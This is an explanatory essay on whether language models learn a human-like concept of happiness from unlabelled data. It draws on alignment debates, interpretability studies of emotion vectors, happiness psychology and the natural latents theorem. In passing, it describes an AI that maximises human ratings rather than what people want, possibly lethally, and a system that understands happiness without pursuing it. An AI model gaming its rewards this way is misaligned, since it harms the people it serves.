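# Do AI systems learn human concepts such as happiness without labels?

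## The claim and the two questions inside it

Most current AI systems learn by predicting text or images that people made. Nobody tells the system which situations in that data are happy. Researchers disagree about whether it still forms something like the human concept of happiness, and whether having that concept would lead the system to act on it. Both questions matter for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. A system meant to promote human happiness needs some concept of what happiness is.

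Eli Tyre and John Wentworth set out the disagreement briefly in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. They began with a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on that risk, that people who rate an AI's outputs make predictable errors, and that an AI that perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. Wentworth, who studies how minds and machines form abstractions, used happiness to illustrate how poorly ratings track what people want. Tyre granted that the everyday notion of happiness doesn't hold up to even a little analysis, but asked whether anyone needs a better one.

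Tyre imagined someone giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations that Tyre would call happy, such as picnics, waterparks, hard work on a project, and a book on a rainy day, along with near misses like going camping and hating it. Tyre thought the AI might pick up what the happy examples have in common and learn a "pretty good" concept that people could use. With enough examples, whatever they left open might not matter. Tyre would not mind if the AI came to prefer happy people who run as computer emulations, but would be horrified if it produced figures that go through the motions of fun without being conscious, so the examples would have to rule that out.

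Wentworth answered that the trillion examples were unnecessary because an AI would come to organise some of its thinking around one or more roughly human-like concepts of happiness without any labelled examples. Wentworth wrote that unsupervised training, which uses data that people have not labelled, "would achieve that goal just fine". But Wentworth added that the AI would not necessarily try to make anyone happy.

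Wentworth explained the gap with the programmer's idea of a pointer, a short reference that one part of a program uses to reach something stored elsewhere. If a system contains a structure that corresponds to happiness, several processes can use it. An inference process can work out new facts about who is happy, a communication process can connect the structure to the word "happiness", and a planning process can treat happiness as the goal. Wentworth calls a system "aligned" to a concept only when the concept is its goal in this way. Wentworth used this picture to make the meaning of "aligned" clear, and did not insist that real AI systems look like this inside.

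Tyre's question therefore splits into two:

- Does the system organise some of its internal processing around a human-like concept of happiness, so that other processes can point to it?
- Does some planning or search process inside the system take that concept as its target and drive behaviour towards it?

Wentworth guessed yes to the first question and no to the second. People can show the same combination. For example, a swindler may know exactly what delights a victim and use that knowledge to empty the victim's bank account. Wentworth also described how Yudkowsky and Alex Turner, who studies how training shapes what AI systems pursue, would probably answer.

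| Researcher | Has the concept? | Plans aim at it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Yes | No | Wentworth's own guess |
| Yudkowsky | No | No | Wentworth's report |
| Turner | Perhaps yes | Perhaps yes | Wentworth's sketch of a possible view |

Nobody in the table answers no to the first question and yes to the second, because on this view a planner can only aim at a concept the system has.

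Two of the table's three rows are second-hand, and Yudkowsky's own statements vary more than the table suggests. In 2022 Yudkowsky described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, took this view to be the root of most of their disagreement and gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. In a milder reply beneath the post, Yudkowsky said that an AI might well have recognisable thoughts about electrons, where only prediction of the natural world is at stake. Yudkowsky expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, including human values, but suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any intended direction. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, a page of the online supplement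 to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that human data makes human-like concepts more salient to AI systems, but add that "this doesn't help much" with what the systems will pursue. The sharper dispute is therefore over whether training can control what an AI pursues. On whether an AI has the concept of happiness at all, Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ over how much that concept depends on the thinker's own make-up.

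Wentworth's yes rests on the idea that some concepts are natural abstractions, summaries of the world that many different predictors would find useful. Wentworth was unsure how well happiness fits that description, because people may use the word for several separate things. The no rests on an argument that training on human ratings rewards high ratings rather than happiness.

Wentworth's two questions are both about the inside of the system, namely which concepts it uses to think and what it plans for. They are easy to confuse with an older distinction between outer and inner alignment, as Tyre did during the dialogue. Outer alignment means that the feedback people give from outside is highest when the system does what they want. Inner alignment means that the system comes to pursue what they want.

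They also require more than accurate prediction. In an earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth imagined simulating some people molecule by molecule. The simulation would predict everything those people do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but a planner would have no simple way to pick the values out. A system has the concept in the relevant sense only if there is some such way to pick it out. The question about targets also assumes that the system plans. Tyre doubted that GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, did much planning, and guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb.

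### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model learns from a simple exercise. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program then reveals the real next token and computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. Consider this passage:

> The clinic rang to say that the lump was harmless. Dana put down the phone and started to …

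Suppose the writer's next word was "laugh". A model that gave "laugh" a probability of 0.40 gets a penalty of about 0.9, using natural logarithms, while a model that gave it 0.02 gets about 3.9. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then moves on to the next token. If "was harmless" is changed to "had spread", "cry" becomes the more likely next word, even though the second sentence stays the same. Neither version names a feeling. A reader infers Dana's mood from the news, and what Dana does from that mood.

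Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, expect the same of models. A frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents these states should predict the text better. This is a reason to expect that models have a concept of mood, but it doesn't show that they do. A model could learn that "laugh" often follows "harmless" without having a concept of mood, and on Dana's passage alone it would seem to predict just as well.

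The exercise is only the first stage of building an AI assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers usually start with pretraining, in which they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model. They then refine the base model for particular uses, which is called post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards are based on people's judgements of the outputs.

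A base model gives cleaner evidence about Wentworth's claim than a finished assistant does, because it shows what a model learns from prediction alone. Post-training adds examples and ratings that people produced for training, so a finished assistant's concept of happiness might come partly from them. Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had already been post-trained.

### What "without labels" can mean

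A label is a judgement that someone attaches to a training example, such as "happy" or "unhappy" for a photograph. Pretraining text has no such labels. The model predicts the next token, and the training program checks the prediction against the token that actually comes next in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning and often count it as a form of unsupervised learning.

Human text is unlabelled only in the sense that nobody marked examples for the task. It still contains many judgments about happiness that people made for their own reasons. Diarists write that they were happy, customers give a blender five stars and explain why, friends end messages with a typed smiley, and newspapers caption photographs "jubilant fans". Sometimes the hidden token is the word "happy" or the closing bracket of an emoticon, so the model trains on the same answer a paid labeller would have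 given.

The choice of training text can also help a model learn a concept. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a model trained to predict the next byte, roughly the next letter, of Amazon product reviews. The training data contained over 82 million reviews, or more than 38 billion bytes, with no labels showing which reviews were favourable. But the researchers wanted the model to form a good representation of sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, and they chose reviews because these resembled that task. Since reviews are written to give a verdict, this choice gave the model a good deal of help in finding sentiment, even without labels.

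Captions further blur the line between labelled and unlabelled data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, a system that connects pictures with text, on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. CLIP learned to match each image in a large batch with its text. Although the people who wrote the captions weren't labelling images for CLIP, a caption such as "happy children on a beach" provides much of the information a label would. To cover many subjects, the researchers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The basic list held every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so it must include "happy". Radford and colleagues found the terminology inconsistent, citing four similar methods whose inventors called them unsupervised, self-supervised,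 weakly supervised and supervised. They preferred the term "natural language supervision".

Vision systems that learn from pictures alone come closer to what "without labels" suggests. SimCLR, for example, learns by recognising two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) compares such systems with systems that also learn from language. The vision-only systems accounted for the vast majority of the explainable variation in how beautiful people found a set of images. Graham, Conwell and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for the feelings that natural images arouse, in *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect*. Neither result shows that a system has a concept of happiness, because a system can register the features that make a scene pleasant to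 look at without representing a person being pleased. Still, the results show that much of people's emotional judgement of images can be predicted using systems trained without language.

These image studies used people's judgements only after the systems had been trained. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict people's ratings from a system's internal numbers. They did this to find out what the system already contained, not to teach it anything. Nearly all the evidence from inside models uses labels in this way.

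### Reading and changing what is inside a model

As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A list of d numbers defines a point in d-dimensional space. Many researchers suspect that a concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the concept applies more strongly the further the point lies along that direction. The idea goes back to studies of word representations, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

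Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions of this kind for 171 emotion words. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 1,200 stories for each emotion, and read a sample to check that the feeling was there. Then they fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. The direction for "happy" is, in essence, a subtraction:

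happy vector = average activation over the happy stories − average activation over the stories for all emotions

They also removed components that vary in emotionally neutral text. An emotion vector is a direction that corresponds to one emotion concept. The emotion words on the stories are labels, but they are used to locate a representation after training.

Researchers can read a direction or steer with it. To read it, they measure how far the model's activations lie along it on new text, a measurement called a probe. To steer, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations, or subtract one, while the model is running, and watch how its output changes. Steering doesn't change the weights, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains, and it can work even where concepts are only approximately straight directions. Some concepts are not straight directions at all. *A Survey on the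 Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which days of the week lie on a circle and other features on spirals.

Researchers can read a concept accurately from a model's activations and still find that deleting the directions they used has little effect. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested eight emotion directions in two small language models. They derived the directions from GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people had labelled with emotions. Probes that used only these directions sorted tweets into positive and negative with 88.66 and 90.70 per cent accuracy. Yet deleting the directions from the activations reduced accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than deleting comparable random directions. The models could apparently do without most of what the probes read,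 perhaps because they hold the same information elsewhere.

A probe can also perform poorly when the model does represent the concept. Lee and colleagues recount work on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for telling black discs from white ones were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network already represented the position of the discs, but in terms that the first labels did not fit. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that, in general, what a direction appears to mean depends on how the researchers' labels line up with structure already in the model. An experimenter who uses one definition of happiness may therefore miss a concept that follows another.

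### Three tests of "human-like"

Wentworth took a human-like concept to be roughly what Tyre means by "happiness", including Tyre's confusions about it. No single measurement can establish that a system has such a concept. Three tests come closer, and a system may pass one and fail another.

**The concept covers the same cases.** It should apply where people would call someone happy and nowhere else. Passages that contain the word are too easy a test, so Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. For instance, activation along the happy vector rises when a user reports a daughter's first steps. Near misses such as Tyre's miserable camping trip are harder, because they resemble happy cases in almost every way. Emulated people, or figures that aren't conscious, are harder still. Agreement on ordinary cases such as picnics is weak evidence of how a system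 would classify these, and people themselves disagree about some of them.

**It stands in the same relations to other concepts.** People put joy close to excitement and opposite sadness. They also tend to order emotions by valence, how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal, how intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 have much the same arrangement. They were not surprised, since a far simpler program given only the emotion words might produce something similar, and they treated the result as a sanity check. That seems right. Placing happiness next to grief would be evidence that a model lacks the human concept, but a model could arrange the emotions correctly and still apply them to the wrong cases.

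**It supports the same inferences.** Someone who judges that a friend is happy draws conclusions about what happened and what the friend will do, and revises the judgement when the facts change. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for something like this with a message from a user who feels great, has just taken some Tylenol, a common painkiller, and wants help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one version, which is safe, and 8,000 in the other, which could kill. The wording is otherwise identical. In the later stages of the model's processing, activation along the "terrified" vector was markedly higher for the large dose. The model had to combine the dose with what it had learned about the drug, because matching cheerful words to a cheerful label could not produce that difference.

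Steering adds to this third kind of evidence because it shows whether the model's later steps depend on the representation. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector while the model was reading about an activity, the model became more likely to choose that activity over others, so the representation affects choices. This change in stated preferences does not show whether the model has any plan whose goal is bliss, for itself or for anyone else.

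## What people mean by happiness

Any test of whether a model has a human-like concept of happiness needs an account of the human concept. Psychologists can say fairly precisely how "happy" relates to other emotion words. People agree much less about which lives are happy.

### Where "happy" sits among other words

In 1957 the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum introduced the semantic differential, a way to measure a word's connotations, the associations it carries beyond its definition. According to Simply Psychology's *Semantic Differential Scale*, they asked large samples of people to rate many people, objects and abstract nouns on seven-point scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or hot and cold. Then they applied factor analysis, which looks for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. If people tend to rate the same things as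 good, kind and clean, a single hidden quantity, or factor, could lie behind all three scales. The method approximates every rating as a weighted sum of a few factors:

rating of a concept on a scale ≈ w₁ × (the concept's score on factor 1) + w₂ × (its score on factor 2) + …

Each scale has a weight on each factor, and the analyst names a factor by looking at the scales with the largest weights on it. Three factors recurred whatever people rated: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation usually explained the most variation in the ratings.

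The semantic differential measures people's attitude to a concept, which is little help in deciding when the concept applies. "Happy" presumably scores high on its evaluation dimension, but so would "puppy" and "holiday".

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, narrowed the question to feelings. Russell proposed that emotion words form a circle, or circumplex, around two axes, now usually called valence and arousal. Pleasure lies at 0°, high arousal at 90°, misery at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. To test this, Russell had 36 students sort 28 words into eight categories spaced 45° apart. For "happy", 21 students chose pleasure, 8 excitement, 5 contentment and 2 arousal. Each choice counts as an arrow of length 1 pointing at its category, and the average arrow gives the word's position:

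(21 arrows at 0° + 8 at 45° + 2 at 90° + 5 at 315°) ÷ 36 → an arrow at 7.8°

"Happy" is nearly pure pleasure with a little arousal, and "miserable", at 188.7°, is almost exactly opposite. The average arrow for "happy" is about 0.85 long, and it would be 1 if all the students had agreed.

The eight ready-made categories could themselves have produced the circle, so Russell asked 34 other students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, to group the words by similarity. He then used a program to place similar words close together. Two dimensions were enough to represent the similarities, and the layout hardly changed. A third map, based on direct ratings of pleasure and arousal, was also similar, and each map accounted for 94 or 95 per cent of the variation in the others. When 343 students rated how well such words described their own feelings that day, two dimensions accounted for only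 45.8 per cent of the variation, although some of the rest was noise, since answers about single words are unreliable.

This layout, which Claude's emotion vectors largely share, leaves out many differences between emotions. It places "pleased" within 15° of "happy", and "angry" close to "afraid", though angry and frightened people behave very differently. Russell also pointed out that emotion words have no sharp boundaries, so a feeling can be happy to some degree between 0 and 1. A model that gives an intermediate answer on whether a contented person is happy may therefore be matching how people use the word.

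### Feeling, memory, prediction and satisfaction

Russell's students were judging moods. People also call a year, a marriage or a whole life happy, and researchers have separate measures for these. The Happier Lives Institute distinguishes how happy people feel right now, how happy they have felt recently, and life satisfaction. Surveys usually measure life satisfaction by asking "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers often call life satisfaction happiness too, but the institute objects that the word ordinarily refers to feelings.

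In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth argued that people's reports of happiness during an activity don't correlate all that well with what they remember afterwards or what they predicted beforehand. Citing a textbook from memory, Wentworth gave the example that a long commute affects happiness far more than people expect, while a bereavement or a crippling injury usually affects long-term happiness less than they expect. This is evidence that the measures differ, but Wentworth gave no correlations to show by how much.

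Wentworth's example of a day at a theme park shows how happiness as experienced can differ from happiness as remembered. Queues took up 95 per cent of the time but about 30 per cent of the memory. If queuing rates 3 out of 10 and the rides rate 9, the day scores 3.3 weighted by time and 7.2 weighted by memory. "Was it a happy day?" could reasonably mean either. Human text mixes these senses with others. A message sent from the queue is about the moment, a review is about a memory, and an advertisement for the park is a prediction.

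Even a single measure leaves room for doubt, because the step from 3 to 4 on a survey scale may not mean as much as the step from 7 to 8. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer the life satisfaction question and then to arrange its eleven numbers along a line, spaced as they had understood them. The numbers started in random positions, so that the screen did not suggest an answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each person's spacing as follows:

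C = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest standard deviation possible)

Scores run from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when one gap takes up the whole line. Among the 883 people who passed checks on attention and understanding, the average score was 0.174 after corrections for careless or incomplete answers. On an eleven-number scale, this means the gaps have a standard deviation of about half a point around an average of one point. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, and other methods mostly gave lower figures. In one of these methods, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in real units.

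Even mildly uneven spacing between the points on a happiness scale can affect a study's conclusions. Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing and found that a plausible respacing of the scale could reverse the direction of about 25 per cent of the results. Allowing any spacing that keeps the numbers in order raises the share to about 60 per cent. The relative size of effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, was more sensitive to spacing than their direction. In comparisons between a model's happiness scores and human ratings, the order of the cases is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

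### Whether a bad person can be happy

Psychologists generally define happiness as a state of mind with plenty of pleasant feeling, little unpleasant feeling and high satisfaction with life. Some philosophers, including Aristotle, hold that a happy life must also be morally good. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested which view fits ordinary people's concept of happiness.

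One of their vignettes describes Sarah, a nurse at a children's hospital who feels good almost every day, rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version, she feels this way because she gives sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears, and in the other because she poisons them with vitamins that contain pesticide. Similar pairs feature an uncle who either reads to his niece or rapes her, and a janitor who either helps disabled students or steals from their lockers to buy alcohol.

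Phillips and colleagues recruited 593 people, about half of them through academic mailing lists, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a character "is happy". They excluded anyone who denied that the character felt good, rarely felt bad and was satisfied. Among participants who read only one version, ratings averaged 6.34 for morally good characters and 5.44 for morally bad ones. Among those who read both versions, and so could see that only the morality differed, the averages were 6.48 and 5.63. Happiness researchers showed the same gap.

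The moral gap does not seem to arise simply because people dislike granting something good to a bad person. Phillips and colleagues showed 125 people a short lecture on research linking happiness either to good things, such as creativity and health, or to bad ones, such as selfishness and discrimination. The second lecture lowered people's opinion of happiness but left the moral gap about the same size. In another experiment, 201 participants rated a contented white supremacist terrorist happier (5.74) than a contented but shallow liar (5.23). Dislike would predict the reverse, as would the simplest moral account, in which people become less happy the worse they are. Phillips and colleagues suggested that a sense of purpose might contribute to happiness.

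Their last experiment, with 400 people, compared moral differences with differences in wealth, work or surroundings. Only some participants learned how the characters felt.

| How the lives differed | Were pleasant feelings described? | Happiness, better life | Happiness, worse life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally | No | 4.65 | 2.20 |
| Morally | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 |
| In wealth, work or surroundings | No | 5.76 | 2.57 |
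| In wealth, work or surroundings | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 |

Poverty or a terrible job affected judgments of happiness mainly because participants took it as evidence of how someone felt. Once they knew the person's feelings, these circumstances made only a small difference, which could have been chance. The difference between moral and immoral lives also shrank but did not disappear. Phillips and colleagues concluded that morality is one of the criteria for happiness. They compared "happy" to "scientist", a word that people may withhold from a professor who runs experiments but has no interest in the truth.

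In a draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reanalysed the first experiment and reached a different conclusion. Even the bad characters scored well above the midpoint of 4, so on average people did call them happy. Of those who read both versions, 67 per cent gave the two characters identical scores. The gap in the averages came from the remaining third, who must have marked the bad character down by about two and a half points.

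Kneer and Haybron suspected that many in this minority doubted the story. One participant wrote that the abusive uncle "is a very sick person and can't really be happy". Others assumed the thieving janitor was an unhappy alcoholic. The nurse kills children, yet about 80 per cent of participants rated her as happy as her kind counterpart, compared with 50 per cent for the uncle. If wickedness itself reduced happiness, participants should have marked the nurse down at least as much as the uncle.

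There is some evidence against this explanation. Phillips and colleagues had asked another 203 people whether the character "is happy" or "feels good". Bad behaviour lowered the first rating from 6.59 to 5.87 but barely changed the second (6.60 and 6.57). But participants had read in the vignettes that the character feels good, so they may just have repeated it. Another version, with 403 participants, measured feelings with a row of faces from miserable to delighted. Participants chose slightly less cheerful faces for the bad characters, but the difference could be due to chance. Hidden distress probably explains only part of the effect.

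For a cleaner test, Kneer and Haybron wrote about wrongs that a character's society accepts, since these need not suggest a troubled mind. Simon, a cheerful plantation owner in the early 1800s, keeps slaves in cruel conditions and sleeps well. Bernard, an equally cheerful doctor, cures people. Another pair contrasted a tribal warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters equally happy. When asked directly, about four in five also said they use "happy" only for a state of mind. The wording of the plantation pair may have hidden a little of the moral effect, because Simon takes "great pleasure" in everyday activities, while Bernard takes pleasure in many of them.

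*The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, a follow-up with 283 people, also by Kneer and Haybron, found that moral character affects judgements of a good life more than judgements of happiness. Bad character lowered ratings of "is happy" by 0.36 standard deviations and ratings of "leads a good life" by 1.02. Simon and characters like him scored well above the midpoint for happiness but only around it for a good life.

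The two sets of vignettes also differ in why the characters feel good. Sarah feels good because she poisons children, whereas Simon enjoys his family, friends and hobbies. *The Good in Happiness* (2014) proposes that being happy, in the ordinary sense, means having positive states of mind that are good to have. On that view, Sarah's delight is not good to have but Simon's pleasure in his hobbies may be, which would help explain why the later vignettes produced a smaller effect. The proposal would not explain why most people still called Sarah happy.

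Most people in these experiments treat happiness as a state of mind, but a minority think it requires something more. The average rating doesn't show this split. If a model given the same stories scored the bad characters at 5.63, it would match the human average exactly but follow neither group's rule.

### Other languages

Nearly all these participants were in the United States or Britain or were native speakers of English, but the broad structure of emotion words seems to be similar across cultures. Osgood found the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity again in dozens of cultures. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) reports that two dimensions of feeling recur in the emotion words of many cultures.

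But two languages can share these dimensions and still divide them up differently. The German *glücklich* can mean either "happy" or "lucky", so some sentences that call a person *glücklich* describe their luck rather than their mood. Kneer and Haybron note the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's argument that "good life" may have no counterpart in many languages. If so, the distinction their participants made between a happy life and a good one may be partly a feature of English. Representing pleasantness would help a system that learns from many languages with all of them, but representing the exact boundary of the English word "happy" would help it mainly with English.

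### One cluster, several or none

Wentworth and Tyre disagreed about how much this matters. Tyre had called happiness a fuzzy concept that many precise concepts would fit well enough. Wentworth replied that a concept can be fuzzy in two ways. It may be a single cluster of cases without a sharp edge, like a bell curve, whose centre and width anyone with enough data can estimate. Or there may be several separate clusters, with no larger cluster that contains them, and nobody has settled which one the word refers to.

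When people are unsure what they mean by a word, Wentworth argued, a learner can't satisfy them by picking any one of the candidates. Suppose Alice wants a "flurgle" but doesn't know whether that is a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. If Bob hands her a petunia, it may not be what she wanted.

Tyre guessed that happiness is somewhere in between, with several tight clusters that overlap enough to form a looser one. In Tyre's view, the parts are at least correlated, so "there's a there, there, to learn at all". Tyre also thought the flurgle comparison was unfair, because Bob had one meaningless word to go on, while an AI in training gets something closer to a million rounds of twenty questions.

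The studies of people fit Tyre's guess best, though none tested it directly. Pleasant feeling, satisfaction and a decent life occur together in most cases people talk about, but not in unusual ones, such as the contented slaveholder. A learner could mistake concepts that overlap like this for a single one, because when two equally common groups follow bell curves of the same width, their combined distribution has only one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

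If happiness is one cluster, a system that learns by prediction has a definite concept to learn, and unclear borderline cases matter little. If it is several overlapping clusters, the system may form a general concept along with narrower ones for mood, satisfaction and living well. All of these would apply to someone enjoying a picnic, but only some would apply to a contented slaveholder, and a planner given "happiness" as its goal might pursue any of them. If there is no overall cluster, the system could still learn to use the word by learning several unrelated meanings, as people do with "bank". It would then understand every sentence about happiness without having a single concept of happiness that a planner could pursue.

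## Why prediction might produce human concepts

Next-token training scores only a model's predictions, and a model could in principle predict well using internal quantities that no person would recognise. Wentworth still expects models to learn human concepts, because real predictors are too small to track everything and have to summarise. Wentworth thinks the most useful summaries are largely the ones people already use. Wentworth first made this argument informally in 2020, and part of it has since become a theorem.

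### From perfect simulation to useful summaries

Any sufficiently good predictor of the world has to predict people, so finding a model that contains human values is easier than identifying those values within it. For example, *Alignment By Default* describes a molecule-by-molecule simulation of people. The simulation lacks what Wentworth calls an embedding, a specification of which patterns among the molecules amount to the people's values.

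Happiness raises the same difficulty. If Dana laughs after hearing that a lump is harmless, a simulation of Dana's molecules would predict the laugh, but no single number in the simulation would represent Dana's mood. The mood would be a very complicated function of the molecules' positions and motions.

Wentworth noticed that the puzzle also arises for trees, where there is evidence from real systems. A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but no simple way to pick them out. Yet neural networks that learn without labels often have a single neuron, a group of neurons or a direction in their activations that responds to trees. Wentworth found it telling that this happens across various network designs and datasets.

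Wentworth's explanation is that a real network has limited capacity. The simulation needs no summaries because it carries all the information forward at every step. A real network can't do that, so it has to discard most of what it receives and keep whatever helps it predict other things. The presence of a tree affects things at a distance, but noise in between drowns out almost all the effects of its bark pattern and the positions of its molecules. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information about something that is relevant far away, and the summary doesn't depend much on what counts as "far away". The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has such summaries and that many different minds and machines come to use them.

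In a text, "far away" could mean a few pages later. The clinic's exact words soon stop mattering to Dana's story, but Dana's relief may affect a conversation with a friend that evening and the decision to book a holiday. A model could use a separate rule for each case, such as predicting "laugh" after "harmless", but it would need an enormous number of rules. Keeping track of the mood would let it make the same predictions with far fewer.

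Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that a good summary of a human includes the human's values, just as a good summary of a tree includes its branching pattern. This answered the objection that human values are not natural because they are a collection of rules of thumb that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce. Trees are also a collection of evolutionary accidents, and "tree" is still a good summary. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of the remaining doubt was about whether the idea works for properties of things as well as for things. Wentworth also considered whether further training could make those values a system's goal, and was much less hopeful about that.

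Wentworth later said that almost every reader had missed the distinction between values and the things people value. Wentworth was confident that people care about natural abstractions, such as trees, cars and other people, and not about random collections of atoms. Wentworth was less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because cultures disagree about them far more than about what a tree is. Although the essay's wording was about values, Wentworth explained that the 70 per cent figure referred to the things people value, and raised it to at least 85 per cent.

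Happiness seems to belong mainly with the things people value, because it is a state a person can be in and people want it for themselves and others. If "happy" describes only a pleasant state of mind, as most participants in the vignette studies thought, Wentworth's more confident estimate should apply. If being happy also requires a decent life, as a minority thought, the concept includes a value judgement and the estimate is less relevant.

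Another reason to expect a predictor of human text to learn the concept of happiness is that people act on it. They take jobs, end marriages and write books for the sake of happiness. Even if the states people call happy had nothing else in common, knowing which states they are would help with prediction, because calling a state happy affects what people do and write. The same reasoning would apply to any concept that people use a lot, however arbitrary.

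### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced the loose phrase "relevant far away" with two exact conditions. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe, such as a mood behind several messages. Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent L is natural if it satisfies both of these conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given L. To someone who already knows L, one part gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
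- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out L. In symbols, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is a standard example. In a container of gas that has settled down, any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact state of one portion is almost no help in predicting the state of another some distance away.

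The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may think in quite different terms. It assumes that they divide the observations into the same two parts, make identical predictions about those parts, and each have a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under these assumptions, Alice could work out her latent from any latent Bob might have if and only if hers is natural.

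For the "if" half, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain all the information they share. That information includes Alice's latent, because she can determine it from either part alone.

For the other half, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Alice can always work out her latent from Bob's, she must be able to work it out from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so she must be able to work it out from X₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

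The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, so Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's does not. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Real concepts satisfy the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Let m be the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that remains once Bob's latent is known, and let r be the most doubt about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing only one of the parts. Then:

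doubt about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ m + 2r

### A hidden mood

Suppose that someone is either happy or unhappy on a given day, with equal odds. The mood leaves traces, such as a message to a friend, a reply to a customer and a line in a diary. Each trace matches the mood with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A reader who sees nine traces goes with the majority, and is wrong if at least five of the nine mislead:

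P(wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.0196

So the reader is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. A second reader sees nine different traces from the same day. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9804² + 0.0196² ≈ 0.96.

Mediation holds exactly here because the traces in the example are, by assumption, independent given the mood. Redundancy holds only approximately because nine traces leave a little uncertainty about the mood. A reader who uses them optimally starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.084 bits on average.

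Now suppose Alice's latent is the mood, and Bob's is anything that fully accounts for the connection between the two sets of traces. Bob's latent might be a much finer scale of moods, or a detailed record of the day's events. With m = 0 and r = 0.084, the theorem implies that the uncertainty about the mood, given Bob's latent, is at most 0.17 bits. Someone who knew Bob's latent and how it relates to the mood could therefore identify the mood with an error rate of at most about 8 per cent.

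The guarantee depends heavily on how many traces each reader has:

| Traces per reader | Majority is wrong | Two readers agree | Doubt left about the mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% | 0.72 bits |
| 9 | 2.0% | 96% | 0.084 bits |
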